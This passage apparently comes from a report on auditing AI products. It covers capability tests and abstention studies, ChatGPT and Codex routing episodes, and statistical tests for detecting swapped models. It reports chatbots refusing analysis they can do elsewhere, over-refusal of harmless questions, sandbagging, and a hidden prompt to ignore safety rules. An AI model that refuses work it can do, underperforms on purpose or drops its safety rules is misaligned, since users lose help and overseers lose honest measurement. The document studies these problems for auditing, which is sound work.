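A success is usually stronger evidence than a failure, and likelihood ratios show by how much. Let e be the probability that an auditor's attempts would succeed if the model had the ability, and g the probability that they would succeed by luck if it didn't. A success favors ability by a factor of e/g, and a failure favors inability by a factor of (1 − g)/(1 − e). A model that can't program will almost never write a working program by luck, so for that task g is close to zero and a single success is nearly conclusive, even if e is small. The ratio for a failure is then about 1/(1 − e), which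 is only two to one if the attempts would reveal the ability half the time, and 20 to one if they would reveal it 95 percent of the time.

Repeating the same attempt helps only up to a point. Suppose the model has the ability, the auditor's method suits it with probability h, and, if so, each try succeeds with probability q. The chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is then e = h(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ), which can never exceed h. If h is one half, even a thousand failures favor inability by no more than two to one. Someone who kept rejecting June GPT-4's code because of its formatting would not have learned whether it could program, however many times they tried. Using three different methods, each with an independent even chance of suiting the model, would raise the limit to eight to one.

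A success shows ability only if it was unaided and unlikely to be luck. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question may be a guess, and a model that repeats an answer given in the prompt hasn't shown that it knew it. Even a real success is evidence only about the model that replied and the task it did, and it doesn't show that the model can do that task reliably.

Research on models that deliberately underperform implies that a black-box test can't prove an ability is absent, however well its designers choose their prompts.

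### Giving the model a fair chance

An auditor should therefore vary the attempts before treating a failure as evidence of inability, starting with clearer instructions. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) gave models problems with a missing fact, such as the price of a 36-minute payphone call when the problem doesn't state the initial rate. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, correctly declined to answer 47.0 percent of the unanswerable problems. With a two-sentence instruction to answer if the information was sufficient and abstain if it wasn't, it declined 74.8 percent.

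The model could do even better than that. Li and Gu then trained it briefly on the payphone problem alone, without telling it the right response, so that it would behave as if it had received the instruction. After this training, it declined 86.1 percent of the unanswerable problems and wrongly declined 3.2 percent of the answerable ones. Outsiders usually can't retrain a closed product this way, so even with careful prompting they may underestimate what it can do.

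Auditors can also break a task into smaller steps. When Chen and colleagues prompted the March version of GPT-4 to work step by step, its score on happy numbers rose from 27.0 to 83.6 percent. The June version mostly did not follow the same prompt and gained only 3.2 points, so a method that works on one version may fail on the next. Giving one instruction at a time can also help. The June version was about as good as the March version at removing quotation marks or adding a comma to each word, but 24 points worse when it had to do both.

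Worked examples can show the model what kind of answer is expected, as long as they don't give away the solution. More tries help when the model succeeds only occasionally. Changing the answer format or having a person read the replies can catch correct answers that a strict automated check would reject.

An auditor can roughly estimate e by making the same attempts on another model known to have the ability. If they often fail there too, their failure on the audited product is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

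### When "I don't know" is right

For some questions, admitting ignorance is the correct response. For example, nobody can calculate a dog's dose of medicine from a per-kilogram figure without knowing the dog's weight. Researchers use the term "abstention" when a model declines to give a definite answer to such a question. The model abstains here because information is missing, whereas in deliberate abstention it does so because of an owner's rule.

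*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models are far from saying "I don't know" exactly when they don't know, so auditors cannot take the statement at face value. The study tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which lacked a necessary detail, rested on a false premise or had no known answer. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set. An AI judge decided whether each reply counted as abstention. The judge was right 88 percent of the time on a sample that people had checked, so small differences between models mean little.

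Bigger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training for step-by-step reasoning made the two models the researchers examined 24 percent worse at it on average, even on mathematics and science. These models often expressed doubt while reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved the results, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubted that it fixed the underlying problem.

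Those models are now old, but newer ones have some of the same problems. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on instructions for robots and found that GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning effort, while model size again made little difference.

A model's failure to say "I don't know" can reflect its behavior rather than an inability to recognize that it can't answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could internally recognize whether a problem was solvable but often didn't say so. Li and Gu found that when Qwen3-4B noted in its reasoning that a fact was missing, it still invented an answer more than 40% of the time.

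*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models with matched controls. It used 194 multiple-choice questions written from Arctic research papers, each with an "I abstain from answering" option. A second version of each question replaced the right answer with another wrong one. A model that knew the subject should have picked the right answer in the first version and abstained in the second.

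Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only about five percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically clear for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. The models differed much more in how often they abstained overall. ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0 percent of the time when the right answer was available and 74.1 percent when it wasn't, while ChatGPT 5.6 Terra almost never abstained. Astra was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to abstain when the right answer was missing, so its abstentions are very weak evidence that the right answer was missing.

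It may be better evidence of what Astra itself knew. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false if the right answer was available, but a model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to abstain. Their published rates imply that when the right answer was available and the model chose an answer, Astra was right about nine times in ten and Terra about half the time. Astra may therefore not have known the answer in many of the cases counted as false abstentions. The quality of the questions is also uncertain, since AI models wrote and checked them and no Arctic expert reviewed a sample.

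### Pictures that don't contain the answer

A high refusal rate on unanswerable questions doesn't show that a model detected what was missing. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (October 2026), Suresh, Dayal and colleagues tested three open models on 900 harmless questions that the accompanying pictures couldn't settle. They asked each question first with no added instruction and then with each of three instructions. An evidence instruction told the model to refuse if the picture didn't contain enough evidence. A safety instruction told it to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones normally. A general instruction told it to refuse anything that "should not be answered", without giving a reason.

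An AI judge then sorted the refusals by their stated reason. These are the results for the smallest model, InternVL3-2B, with the instruction placed before the question:

| Added instruction | Answered | Refused, citing the evidence | Refused, citing safety | Refused, no clear reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 775 | 77 | 0 | 48 |
| Evidence | 532 | 285 | 0 | 83 |
| Safety | 656 | 144 | 12 | 88 |
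| General | 402 | 336 | 0 | 162 |

The picture and question stayed the same, so the instruction explains the differences between the rows. Every question was harmless, so a refusal that cited danger must have been prompted by something other than the request. None of the three models gave such a refusal without the safety instruction. With it, they did so for at most 22 of the 900 questions, or 2.4 percent. Safety wording does carry over to harmless questions, but the models rarely cited safety explicitly as their reason for refusing.

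The safety instruction added 119 refusals overall in the smallest model, but only 12 of them cited safety. The others cited the evidence or gave no clear reason, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have missed most of the instruction's effect. The two larger models showed a much smaller increase or none.

The evidence instruction may have reminded the models to check the picture, or it may only have made them more willing to refuse. The general instruction didn't mention the picture, yet it produced even more refusals from the smallest model, and most of those refusals cited the evidence. All 900 questions were unanswerable, so extra caution always looked like better judgment. Adding similar questions that the picture could answer would help separate the two explanations, because a model that was only more willing to refuse would start refusing those too.

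Moving the instruction from before the question to after it also switched between 14 and 24 percent of the responses between an answer and a refusal, depending on the model and instruction. An auditor who tries only one placement could easily mistake the result for a fixed limit of the model.

### The "learned incapacity" conversation

The chatbot that called a function "not available" when asked about its own provider is a harder case, because nobody tested it under controlled conditions. Lee introduced the term "learned incapacity" for this pattern, in which training seems to make a model withhold analysis it can do elsewhere. The term describes the behavior without implying that anyone intended it.

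The evidence is a conversation Lee had with the product in Korean in December 2025. Lee selected it because it showed this pattern, and also labeled the turns and translated the excerpts. The paper's companion files contain edited English versions of 18 of the 86 turns, but the full transcript is private and the paper doesn't name the product.

To argue that the chatbot did not lack knowledge, Lee relies mainly on examples such as its detailed assessment of whether an AI hiring startup could succeed in South Korea. That assessment is good evidence that the chatbot could analyze a business from public information. It applied a stricter standard when it then required internal documents before judging its provider.

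But the questions weren't closely matched. Lee asked about the startup's market prospects and about the provider's motives, including whether it had trained the chatbot to push customers toward a paid API. Public information can support a market forecast much more easily than a finding about a company's private intentions, so the chatbot may really have lacked the information to answer the second question. Lee accepts that missing information could explain refusals on tasks that need internal documents, but argues that it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

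The chatbot mostly gave ordinary answers for the first 30 or so turns and refused more often later, as questions about the provider accumulated. By then Lee had also been deliberately pressing it about its contradictions. The refusals could have come from the subject, the length of the conversation or the pressure, and a single conversation isn't enough to separate these.

The chatbot did discuss its provider after Lee called the provider "company X" and the chatbot "Model-Z". It described a special rule that suppressed statements about the company. Its answers don't prove a hidden ability, because Lee had already proposed much of that theory in the conversation and the chatbot may have just elaborated on it.

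Lee also fits a mathematical model to the conversation. In this model, refusals become more likely as G = A − C rises, where A is the pressure to follow policy and C is the chatbot's competence. The model estimates a separate G for each of the 86 turns from the labels Lee had assigned to them. It can describe when the refusals occurred but can't test whether policy caused them, and Lee presents it only as a description.

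A direct comparison would make it much easier to rule out missing knowledge. An auditor could paste equally detailed public documents about the provider and a rival into separate new chats, ask the same question about each company, and repeat this many times. The question should be answerable from the documents, such as whether a price increase breaks a published promise. If the chatbot answered for the rival but refused for the provider, missing knowledge would no longer be a plausible explanation. The auditor could then swap the company names in the documents to see whether the name alone was enough to cause the refusal.

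## Requests that ChatGPT and Codex sent to another model

Comparing chats, as suggested for Lee's chatbot, works only if the same model answers in all of them. Three times between August 2025 and February 2026, users of ChatGPT and of OpenAI's coding agent Codex suspected that a different or weaker model was answering. They were at least partly right each time, but the causes differed.

| Date | Model the user chose | Model that apparently answered | Likely cause |
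|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5, with automatic switching | A weaker GPT-5 variant | Routing failure |
| September 2025 | GPT-4o or GPT-5 | A GPT-5 variant for sensitive topics | Policy routing |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 | Policy routing, with misfires |

### A faulty switch at the GPT-5 launch

Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model, although OpenAI had disclosed the router that switched between its faster and slower models. Within days, developers complained that performance had dropped, and other users wanted their old models back. Some suspected that OpenAI was misleading them on purpose.

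The complaints were about answer quality, which is weak evidence of a routing problem. The router might have been broken, it might have worked as designed but underestimated hard questions, or GPT-5's best model might have disappointed users. William Falcon, who runs the AI platform Lightning AI, told Goldman that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was "not noticeably better". Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose lab studies routing, suspected that the router sometimes split one query between two models and joined contradictory replies, but couldn't confirm it.

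OpenAI then said it had fixed buggy routing, and that statement is the main reason to call this a routing failure. It also raised usage limits and brought back GPT-4o for Pro users. Because these changes came together, someone who got better answers the following week couldn't tell which one had helped.

A user could have learned more by asking the same hard question with and without the words "think hard about this", which the router was supposed to take into account. If the answers improved, the system had the ability but the router hadn't been using it. If they didn't, either the router had failed to switch to the slower model or that model was no better. Choosing the slower model by hand, on plans that allowed it, would have shown which.

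Four months later, OpenAI produced a similar effect deliberately. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes a release note of December 11, 2025, announcing the end of automatic switching to a reasoning model for Free and Go users. Their hard questions then stayed with the fast model by default, as they might have if the switch had failed. An auditor who saw only the answers could easily have mistaken this change for the August fault.

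### Emotional messages in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected.

By September 27, users were reporting that another model was answering their emotional messages. Many were paying subscribers who wanted to stay with GPT-4o or GPT-5. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that they couldn't turn the switching off and that it was hard to tell when it happened. One user called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater".

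Users found better evidence of switching in the data sent between OpenAI's servers and their browsers than in changes of tone. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), by a user writing as Lex, examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. When a message went to another model, three fields in the data showed that an "autoswitcher" was on, that it had made the choice, and that the reply came from "gpt-5-chat-safety". The Decoder reported that other users had confirmed similar results and had also found a model called "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to handle requests for something potentially illegal.

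Random variation could explain a change in a model's tone, but not a different model's name in these fields. The name doesn't show whether "gpt-5-chat-safety" had its own training or was GPT-5 with a stricter system prompt. Because Lex had selected GPT-5, the data are only indirect evidence about messages to GPT-4o.

OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed the routing in a statement that Willison reproduced. Turley acknowledged "the strong reactions to 4o responses" and said ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. But the user has to ask in a new message, which the router might send to a different model from the one that wrote the disputed reply.

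This was policy routing, since OpenAI planned it, announced it and then confirmed it. OpenAI had disclosed the plan 25 days before users found the switching, but it hadn't given the start date or the model's name, and ChatGPT showed no notice when it switched. Lex's description of the router as "previously undisclosed" is therefore only partly right.

It is less clear whether the router also caught messages that OpenAI did not intend it to. One message sent to the safety model was "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus". Nexus was Lex's name for ChatGPT's persona. Nothing in the message suggests acute distress, so rerouting it looks like a mistake by the standard of the September 2 post. Turley's phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" is much broader and could cover it. A month later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) listed emotional reliance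 on AI as one of three priorities for its safety work, so OpenAI may have wanted the router to catch affectionate messages to a named persona.

Lex also compared two similar instructions. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Lex treats this as proof that personal framing triggers the switch. The comparison is a useful clue, but the second message added both praise and a name, and came at a different point in the conversation. Lex also looked for common features in the messages that had gone to the safety model. That can suggest a trigger, but it doesn't show how many equally emotional messages stayed with GPT-5.

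### Security work in Codex

OpenAI gave more detailed warnings before the Codex episode. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning it might remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published on February 5, explained that requests with signs of elevated cyber risk might go automatically to GPT-5.2. Users who thought OpenAI had misclassified them could report it or apply for full access.

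ChatGPT and Codex could send a request to another model because of the account it came from as well as its content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that reads prompts, tool calls and outputs, and a system of "strikes" that tracks each account's risk over time. People who often used the riskier security functions would have to verify their identity to keep access. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, warns that the checks might affect legitimate security work "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers".

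A week later, a subscriber who had been using Codex since the morning noticed that it had become much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on Codex's logs and described the result on the programmers' forum Hacker News (*Ask HN*, 2026). The model field of a completed reply was "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". According to a follow-up in the thread, the problem returned even though the account was verified.

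The slowdown alone was weak evidence of a switch. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, also titled *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor on one of its first days and suspected heavy demand. The log is much stronger evidence, because the fallback model listed in it is the one OpenAI had announced. But the log doesn't include the reason for the switch, so it can't show whether the subscriber had done something the monitor was meant to catch.

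OpenAI's documents establish that the policy existed, but the evidence for a bug is weaker. A forum commenter wrote that a bug had led OpenAI to wrongly flag some users for cyber abuse, and that the company seemed to have fixed it. The commenter quoted OpenAI's policy at length but gave no source for the bug.

Other forum claims have even less evidence. One participant in the community thread accused OpenAI of using "false triggers" to take GPT-5.3-Codex away from people, and thought it was also testing different models on users without telling them. The same post includes an unattributed passage that reads like a statement from OpenAI, with instructions for affected users to verify their identity and a promise that Codex will in future notify users when a request goes to another model. If the passage is genuine, Codex was not yet reliably telling users about the switches.

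If the account of the bug is also right, the episode combined OpenAI's deliberate policy of sending flagged requests to GPT-5.2 with a bug that flagged the wrong people. The switch worked as designed but acted on bad information, so these cases are misfires. In August 2025, by contrast, the routing itself was faulty. Fixing the flagging bug would remove the mistaken flags but leave the policy in place.

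Harmless work continued to trigger the check after February. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* describes dozens of complaints on Codex's public issue tracker. In one from April 2026, a user had been flagged while reorganizing the code for an app's interface, and OpenAI replied, "Thanks for reporting. This will help us tune our classifier." OpenAI had expected such errors and warned that it was still calibrating the classifiers. A bug that suddenly flagged people who did no security work would be a separate problem, but one user's log would look the same whether the cause was a bug or a poorly calibrated classifier.

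### How many people were affected

OpenAI's October 2025 post gives figures relevant to the September episode, but they cover people in distress rather than people whose messages went to another model. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group, so the total is at most 3,700 per million weekly users.

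The number of users whose messages were sent to another model could be much higher than the number who showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, partly because such signs are so rare. OpenAI estimated that they appeared in 0.05 percent of messages, or 500 in a million. Suppose a check catches 90 percent of those messages and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. It would flag 450 messages correctly and about 5,000 wrongly, so about 11 out of 12 flagged messages would be harmless. The two accuracy figures are invented, but OpenAI makes the same general point in a footnote, where it accepts some false positives in order to detect more real cases. Even a fairly accurate check would therefore be likely to produce many complaints about harmless messages.

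There is less evidence about how many users the other two episodes affected. Goldman's report on the GPT-5 launch gives no count. In *Cybersecurity checks*, part of its current developer documentation, OpenAI expects the checks to affect "only a small portion of traffic". That forecast covers newer models in the API, where a flagged request gets an error instead of an answer from another model, so it can't be used to estimate how many Codex users got answers from GPT-5.2 in February.

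### Finding what triggered the switch

An outsider can test for the trigger by changing one thing at a time and recording which model answers. The best evidence of which model answered is a notice or a model field. Vaughan gives a one-line command that sends Codex a trivial request and prints the model field. If a product has neither, the auditor must identify the model statistically from its answers.

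| Comparison | Result | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The same task in neutral and sensitive wording | Only the sensitive version changes model | The wording or topic |
| The same message alone and late in a long conversation | Only the message in the long conversation changes model | Something earlier in the conversation |
| A harmless request from two accounts at the same time | Only one account gets the other model | That account's history or status |
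| A security request from a verified and an unverified account | Only the unverified account gets the other model | A check that verification relaxes |
| A harmless request from many unrelated accounts | Most accounts get the other model | A general fault or a change for everyone |

An auditor could turn Lex's pair of instructions into a proper experiment by testing four versions of the same request: plain, with praise, with the name Nexus, and with both. The auditor would send each version many times, at the same point in copies of the same conversation. If only the versions with the name were sent to another model, the name would be the trigger and the praise would be irrelevant.

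For Codex, the auditor could keep the task the same and change one word in the code. Vaughan's later article, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), lists ordinary programming terms that users believe set off the classifier, including "token", "secrets" and "scan". The auditor could rename a variable from "token" to "ticket", which doesn't change what the program does. If the switching then stopped, the classifier was probably reacting to the word. If it continued, the cause could be what the code does, or the account.

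If a message goes to another model only when it comes at the end of a long emotional conversation, the cause may be the emotion or just the length. Sending the same message after a neutral conversation of the same length would help separate the two. In Codex, the monitor also reads tool calls and outputs, so the switch may be caused by text the user didn't type. A harmless instruction could go to another model because Codex had opened a file about malware ten minutes earlier.

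Earlier context can carry over into a new chat. OpenAI now uses "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern. They are meant for rare cases, but an auditor who tests messages about suicide could trigger one. A separate account with no such history is a safer control.

To test the effect of verification, it is better to run the same requests on one account before and after it is verified than to compare a verified account with an unverified one. People who verify themselves for security work have usually been doing more of it, so their accounts may have more flags. Running the same requests on both dates from a second account that stays unverified would reveal any general change. OpenAI has published a comparison of default and trusted access that uses the same request, for code demonstrating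 a known vulnerability. With default access, GPT-5.5 flagged the request and invited the user to apply for trusted access.

The verified user on Hacker News still got GPT-5.2, so verification evidently didn't prevent every switch. This could be due to the published policy, under which verified users remain subject to monitoring, or to a bug.

To test whether a flag stays with an account, the auditor could send a harmless request, then a security request, then the same harmless request in a new session. If the harmless request went to the fallback only the second time, the security request probably changed the account's status. A second account sending only harmless requests at the same times would help rule out a server fault. Vaughan cites reports that flags carried over into unrelated sessions and persisted after logging out, which is consistent with an account-level trigger.

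This carryover also makes the check's error rate harder to measure. If the check wrongly flags one harmless request in 200, an auditor needs about 600 requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But once an account is flagged, all its later requests may go to the fallback, so one mistake could cause 300 switches. The auditor should spread the requests over many accounts and count only the first switch on each.

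Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that the original GPT-5 models were due to leave along with GPT-4o, so it is too late to run these tests on the ChatGPT of September 2025. Codex has also changed. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a visible notice, a delay while an extra check runs, and an optional retry with a less capable model. Recent activity can temporarily extend the extra checks to every request from an account, including harmless ones. An auditor testing that version would need to record notices and delays as well as the model's name.

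## Misrouted requests and tests of which model answered

OpenAI deliberately sent flagged Codex requests to GPT-5.2. At Anthropic in August 2025, a fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, and two other faults degraded the answers to requests that had gone to the right servers. Users could tell something was wrong, but they reported different problems.

### Three faults at Anthropic

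Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (September 17, 2025) reports that from August 5, some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers that the company was preparing for a context window of one million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and customers did not yet have access to one that large.

The second fault began on August 25, when a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. This put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and syntax errors in code. The third fault came from an update that Anthropic installed the same day, which triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes excluded the most probable next token from the choices.

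| Fault | Models | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4 and finished installing the fix by September 18 |
| Stray characters | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | August 25–28 |
| Stray characters | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| Missing top word | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | From August 25; Anthropic reversed the update for Haiku on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12 |

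Only the first of these is a routing failure. In the other two cases the right model was running on a server that didn't work properly.

At first, 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent on August 31. For customers who used Claude through other companies, the share peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's Bedrock and under 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI.

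About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. This is higher than the 16 percent figure for requests because each person sends many messages. Even at the early rate of 0.8 percent, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have had about a 30 percent chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). In practice the requests weren't independent, because the routing was "sticky". After one request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so one programmer could be affected repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing.

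The three faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates. Anthropic described the result as a "confusing mix of reports" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). The compiler bug was especially hard to pin down because its behavior depended on unrelated things, such as whether an engineer had debugging tools switched on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A Hacker News commenter who used Claude Code through Vertex AI had never noticed any decline, which fits the tiny share of misrouted requests there.

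Anthropic's own tests missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and a benchmark that scores only the final answer may then show no drop. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use, where a routing fault would show up.

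The company denied ever reducing quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". This is easy to believe for the stray characters, since putting Thai letters in an answer saves no computation. Outsiders have mainly Anthropic's word about the routing, although its account is detailed and includes figures that embarrass the company. The first public version, in the incident log *Model output quality* (2025) on September 9, was vaguer. It listed two bugs and put the misrouting at "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests.

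### Asking the model its name

Users who suspect they have been switched to another model often ask the chatbot which model it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* with four open models and quantized versions of them. Quantization stores a model's weights with less precision, which makes the model cheaper to run and can make it slightly worse.

The researchers put questions such as "Who are you?" to each version 500 times. The models named their family, such as Gemma, and their developer, but not their size or whether they were quantized. When asked directly about these details, they were right less than 5 percent of the time and often refused or made up a number. If a company replaced a large model with a small one from the same family, the answer would still give the same name.

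A system prompt can change even the family name a model gives. When researchers told models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, the models identified themselves correctly much less often. Some replies contradicted the prompt, so the method doesn't always work.

A model cannot inspect its own weights, so the name it gives comes from its training or its instructions. If the product's software puts the active model's name in the system prompt, the answer is as reliable as that software. This may be how OpenAI meant to keep its promise that ChatGPT would name the model on request. Without the name in the prompt, the answer is modest evidence of the model's family and almost no evidence of its version.

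### Comparing two sets of answers

Comparing the text that two services produce is more reliable. One answer from each is not enough, because a model rarely gives the same long answer twice. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead compares distributions, meaning all the answers a model might give and how often it gives each.

Let P(y | x) be the probability that a trusted reference model responds to prompt x with text y, and let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the service under test. The null hypothesis is that P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt in the test. The auditor collects responses from both and rejects the hypothesis if the two sets of responses differ by more than chance would explain.

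To measure the difference, Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a kernel, k, which is a function that scores how similar two texts are. Theirs counts the positions at which the texts have the same character, so "cat" and "rat" score 2 and "cat" and "dog" score 0. For a single prompt,

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

where p and p′ are separate answers from the reference, q and q′ are separate answers from the service, and E is the average. If both sets come from the same distribution, answers resemble those from the other side as much as those from their own side, and the terms cancel out.

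Suppose an auditor asks the reference and the service three times each for a three-letter animal name. The reference gives "cat", "cat" and "rat", and the service gives "dog", "dog" and "cat".

| Pairs | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Within the reference | 3, 2, 2 | 7/3 |
| Within the service | 3, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Between the two | 3, 3, 2 and six zeros | 8/9 |

The MMD is 7/3 + 1 − 16/9, or about 1.56. To judge whether that is large, the auditor pools the six answers and recalculates the MMD for each of the ten ways to divide them into two groups of three. Four of the ten give a value of 1.56 or more, so the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing distinguishes the two services, is 0.4. With only three answers from each service, the p-value can't be lower than 0.1, so the test could never meet the usual 5 percent threshold.

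Gao and colleagues took 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and collected an average of ten continuations per snippet from each of the two systems being compared. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4 percent. The differences in this experiment were quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in the text. The test did poorly at detecting the mildest quantization, which halved the precision of the weights.

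Swapping in a completely different model was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test caught every swap in every trial, except for some swaps between Llama models, which it caught about three-quarters of the time.

In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Every service from Perplexity failed, while those from Azure and Together AI all passed. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.) Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. This doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model, because a different randomness setting might also explain why its answers were less varied than the original's.

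### Ranking one answer among a hundred

A dishonest provider could watch for users who ask the same question ten times, since this is unusual behavior. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repetition by taking 100 prompts from real chatbot conversations and sending each to the service once.

The auditor also needs a copy of the genuine model and has it answer each prompt 100 times. The auditor scores every answer, including the service's, by where each of its words ranked in the genuine model's list of likely next words. For each prompt, r is the share of the copy's 100 answers that score lower than the service's answer, with ties broken at random. If the service runs the genuine model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so over 100 prompts about ten values should fall in each tenth of that range.

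A statistic called Cramér–von Mises measures how uneven the values are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ[(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the ith smallest value. With two prompts, values of 0.25 and 0.75 are evenly spread and give 0.04, the minimum. Values of 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.50, because both of the service's answers would be unusual for the genuine model.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests on services that replaced some share of the answers, from none to all. These are the average detection rates over that whole range, so detection of a complete replacement would be higher:

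| Change | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |
| Hidden prompt to ignore safety rules | 86–90% | 75–82% |

Both tests had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, so a detection rate near 5 percent is no better than chance. Both mostly failed to detect the milder 8-bit quantization.

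False alarms were also more common than intended. When the researchers ran the same models on another type of graphics chip, the rank test raised an alarm 6 to 9 percent of the time and MMD 8 to 14 percent. On one commercial service, MMD flagged Mistral every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21 percent.

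*DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking whether providers run models correctly, notes that MMD works on any service because it needs only answers, while the rank test also needs the reference model's internal probabilities. That limits the rank test to models whose weights are public.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, identifies models by what they know and by the mistakes they repeat. For example, when asked for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, GPT-5.4 reliably answers 126°C. Correct or not, this answer helps identify GPT-5.4 as long as the model keeps giving it and other models tend to give different ones.

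Questions used to test which model answered should be of medium difficulty. On easy questions, other models matched the reference model's answers 78 to 96 percent of the time, which makes the models hard to tell apart. On very obscure questions, the reference model matched its own earlier answers less than half the time. On questions of medium difficulty, it matched its own earlier answers 84 to 93 percent of the time, while other models matched its answers 44 to 79 percent of the time.

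The auditor has the official API propose such questions, keeps those with stable answers, and asks them again to see how often the official model contradicts itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted itself on about three of 224 questions, or 1.3 percent. Because three is a small number to estimate a rate from, the researchers use a cautious upper limit of about 4.4 percent. The test would then flag a reseller's "Sonnet 4.6" only if it gave at least 16 mismatches in 224. One reseller had about 30 mismatches, a rate of 13.4 percent.

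Fang and colleagues tested 16 models this way, using 105 to 681 questions for each. They caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was in the same price class or a cheaper one. They had no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself, or in 28 more in September 2026 that included newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Zero in 44 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7 percent. A few false alarms did occur under more unusual instructions, such as a system prompt that asked for approximate answers. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents, not counting the work of finding the questions.

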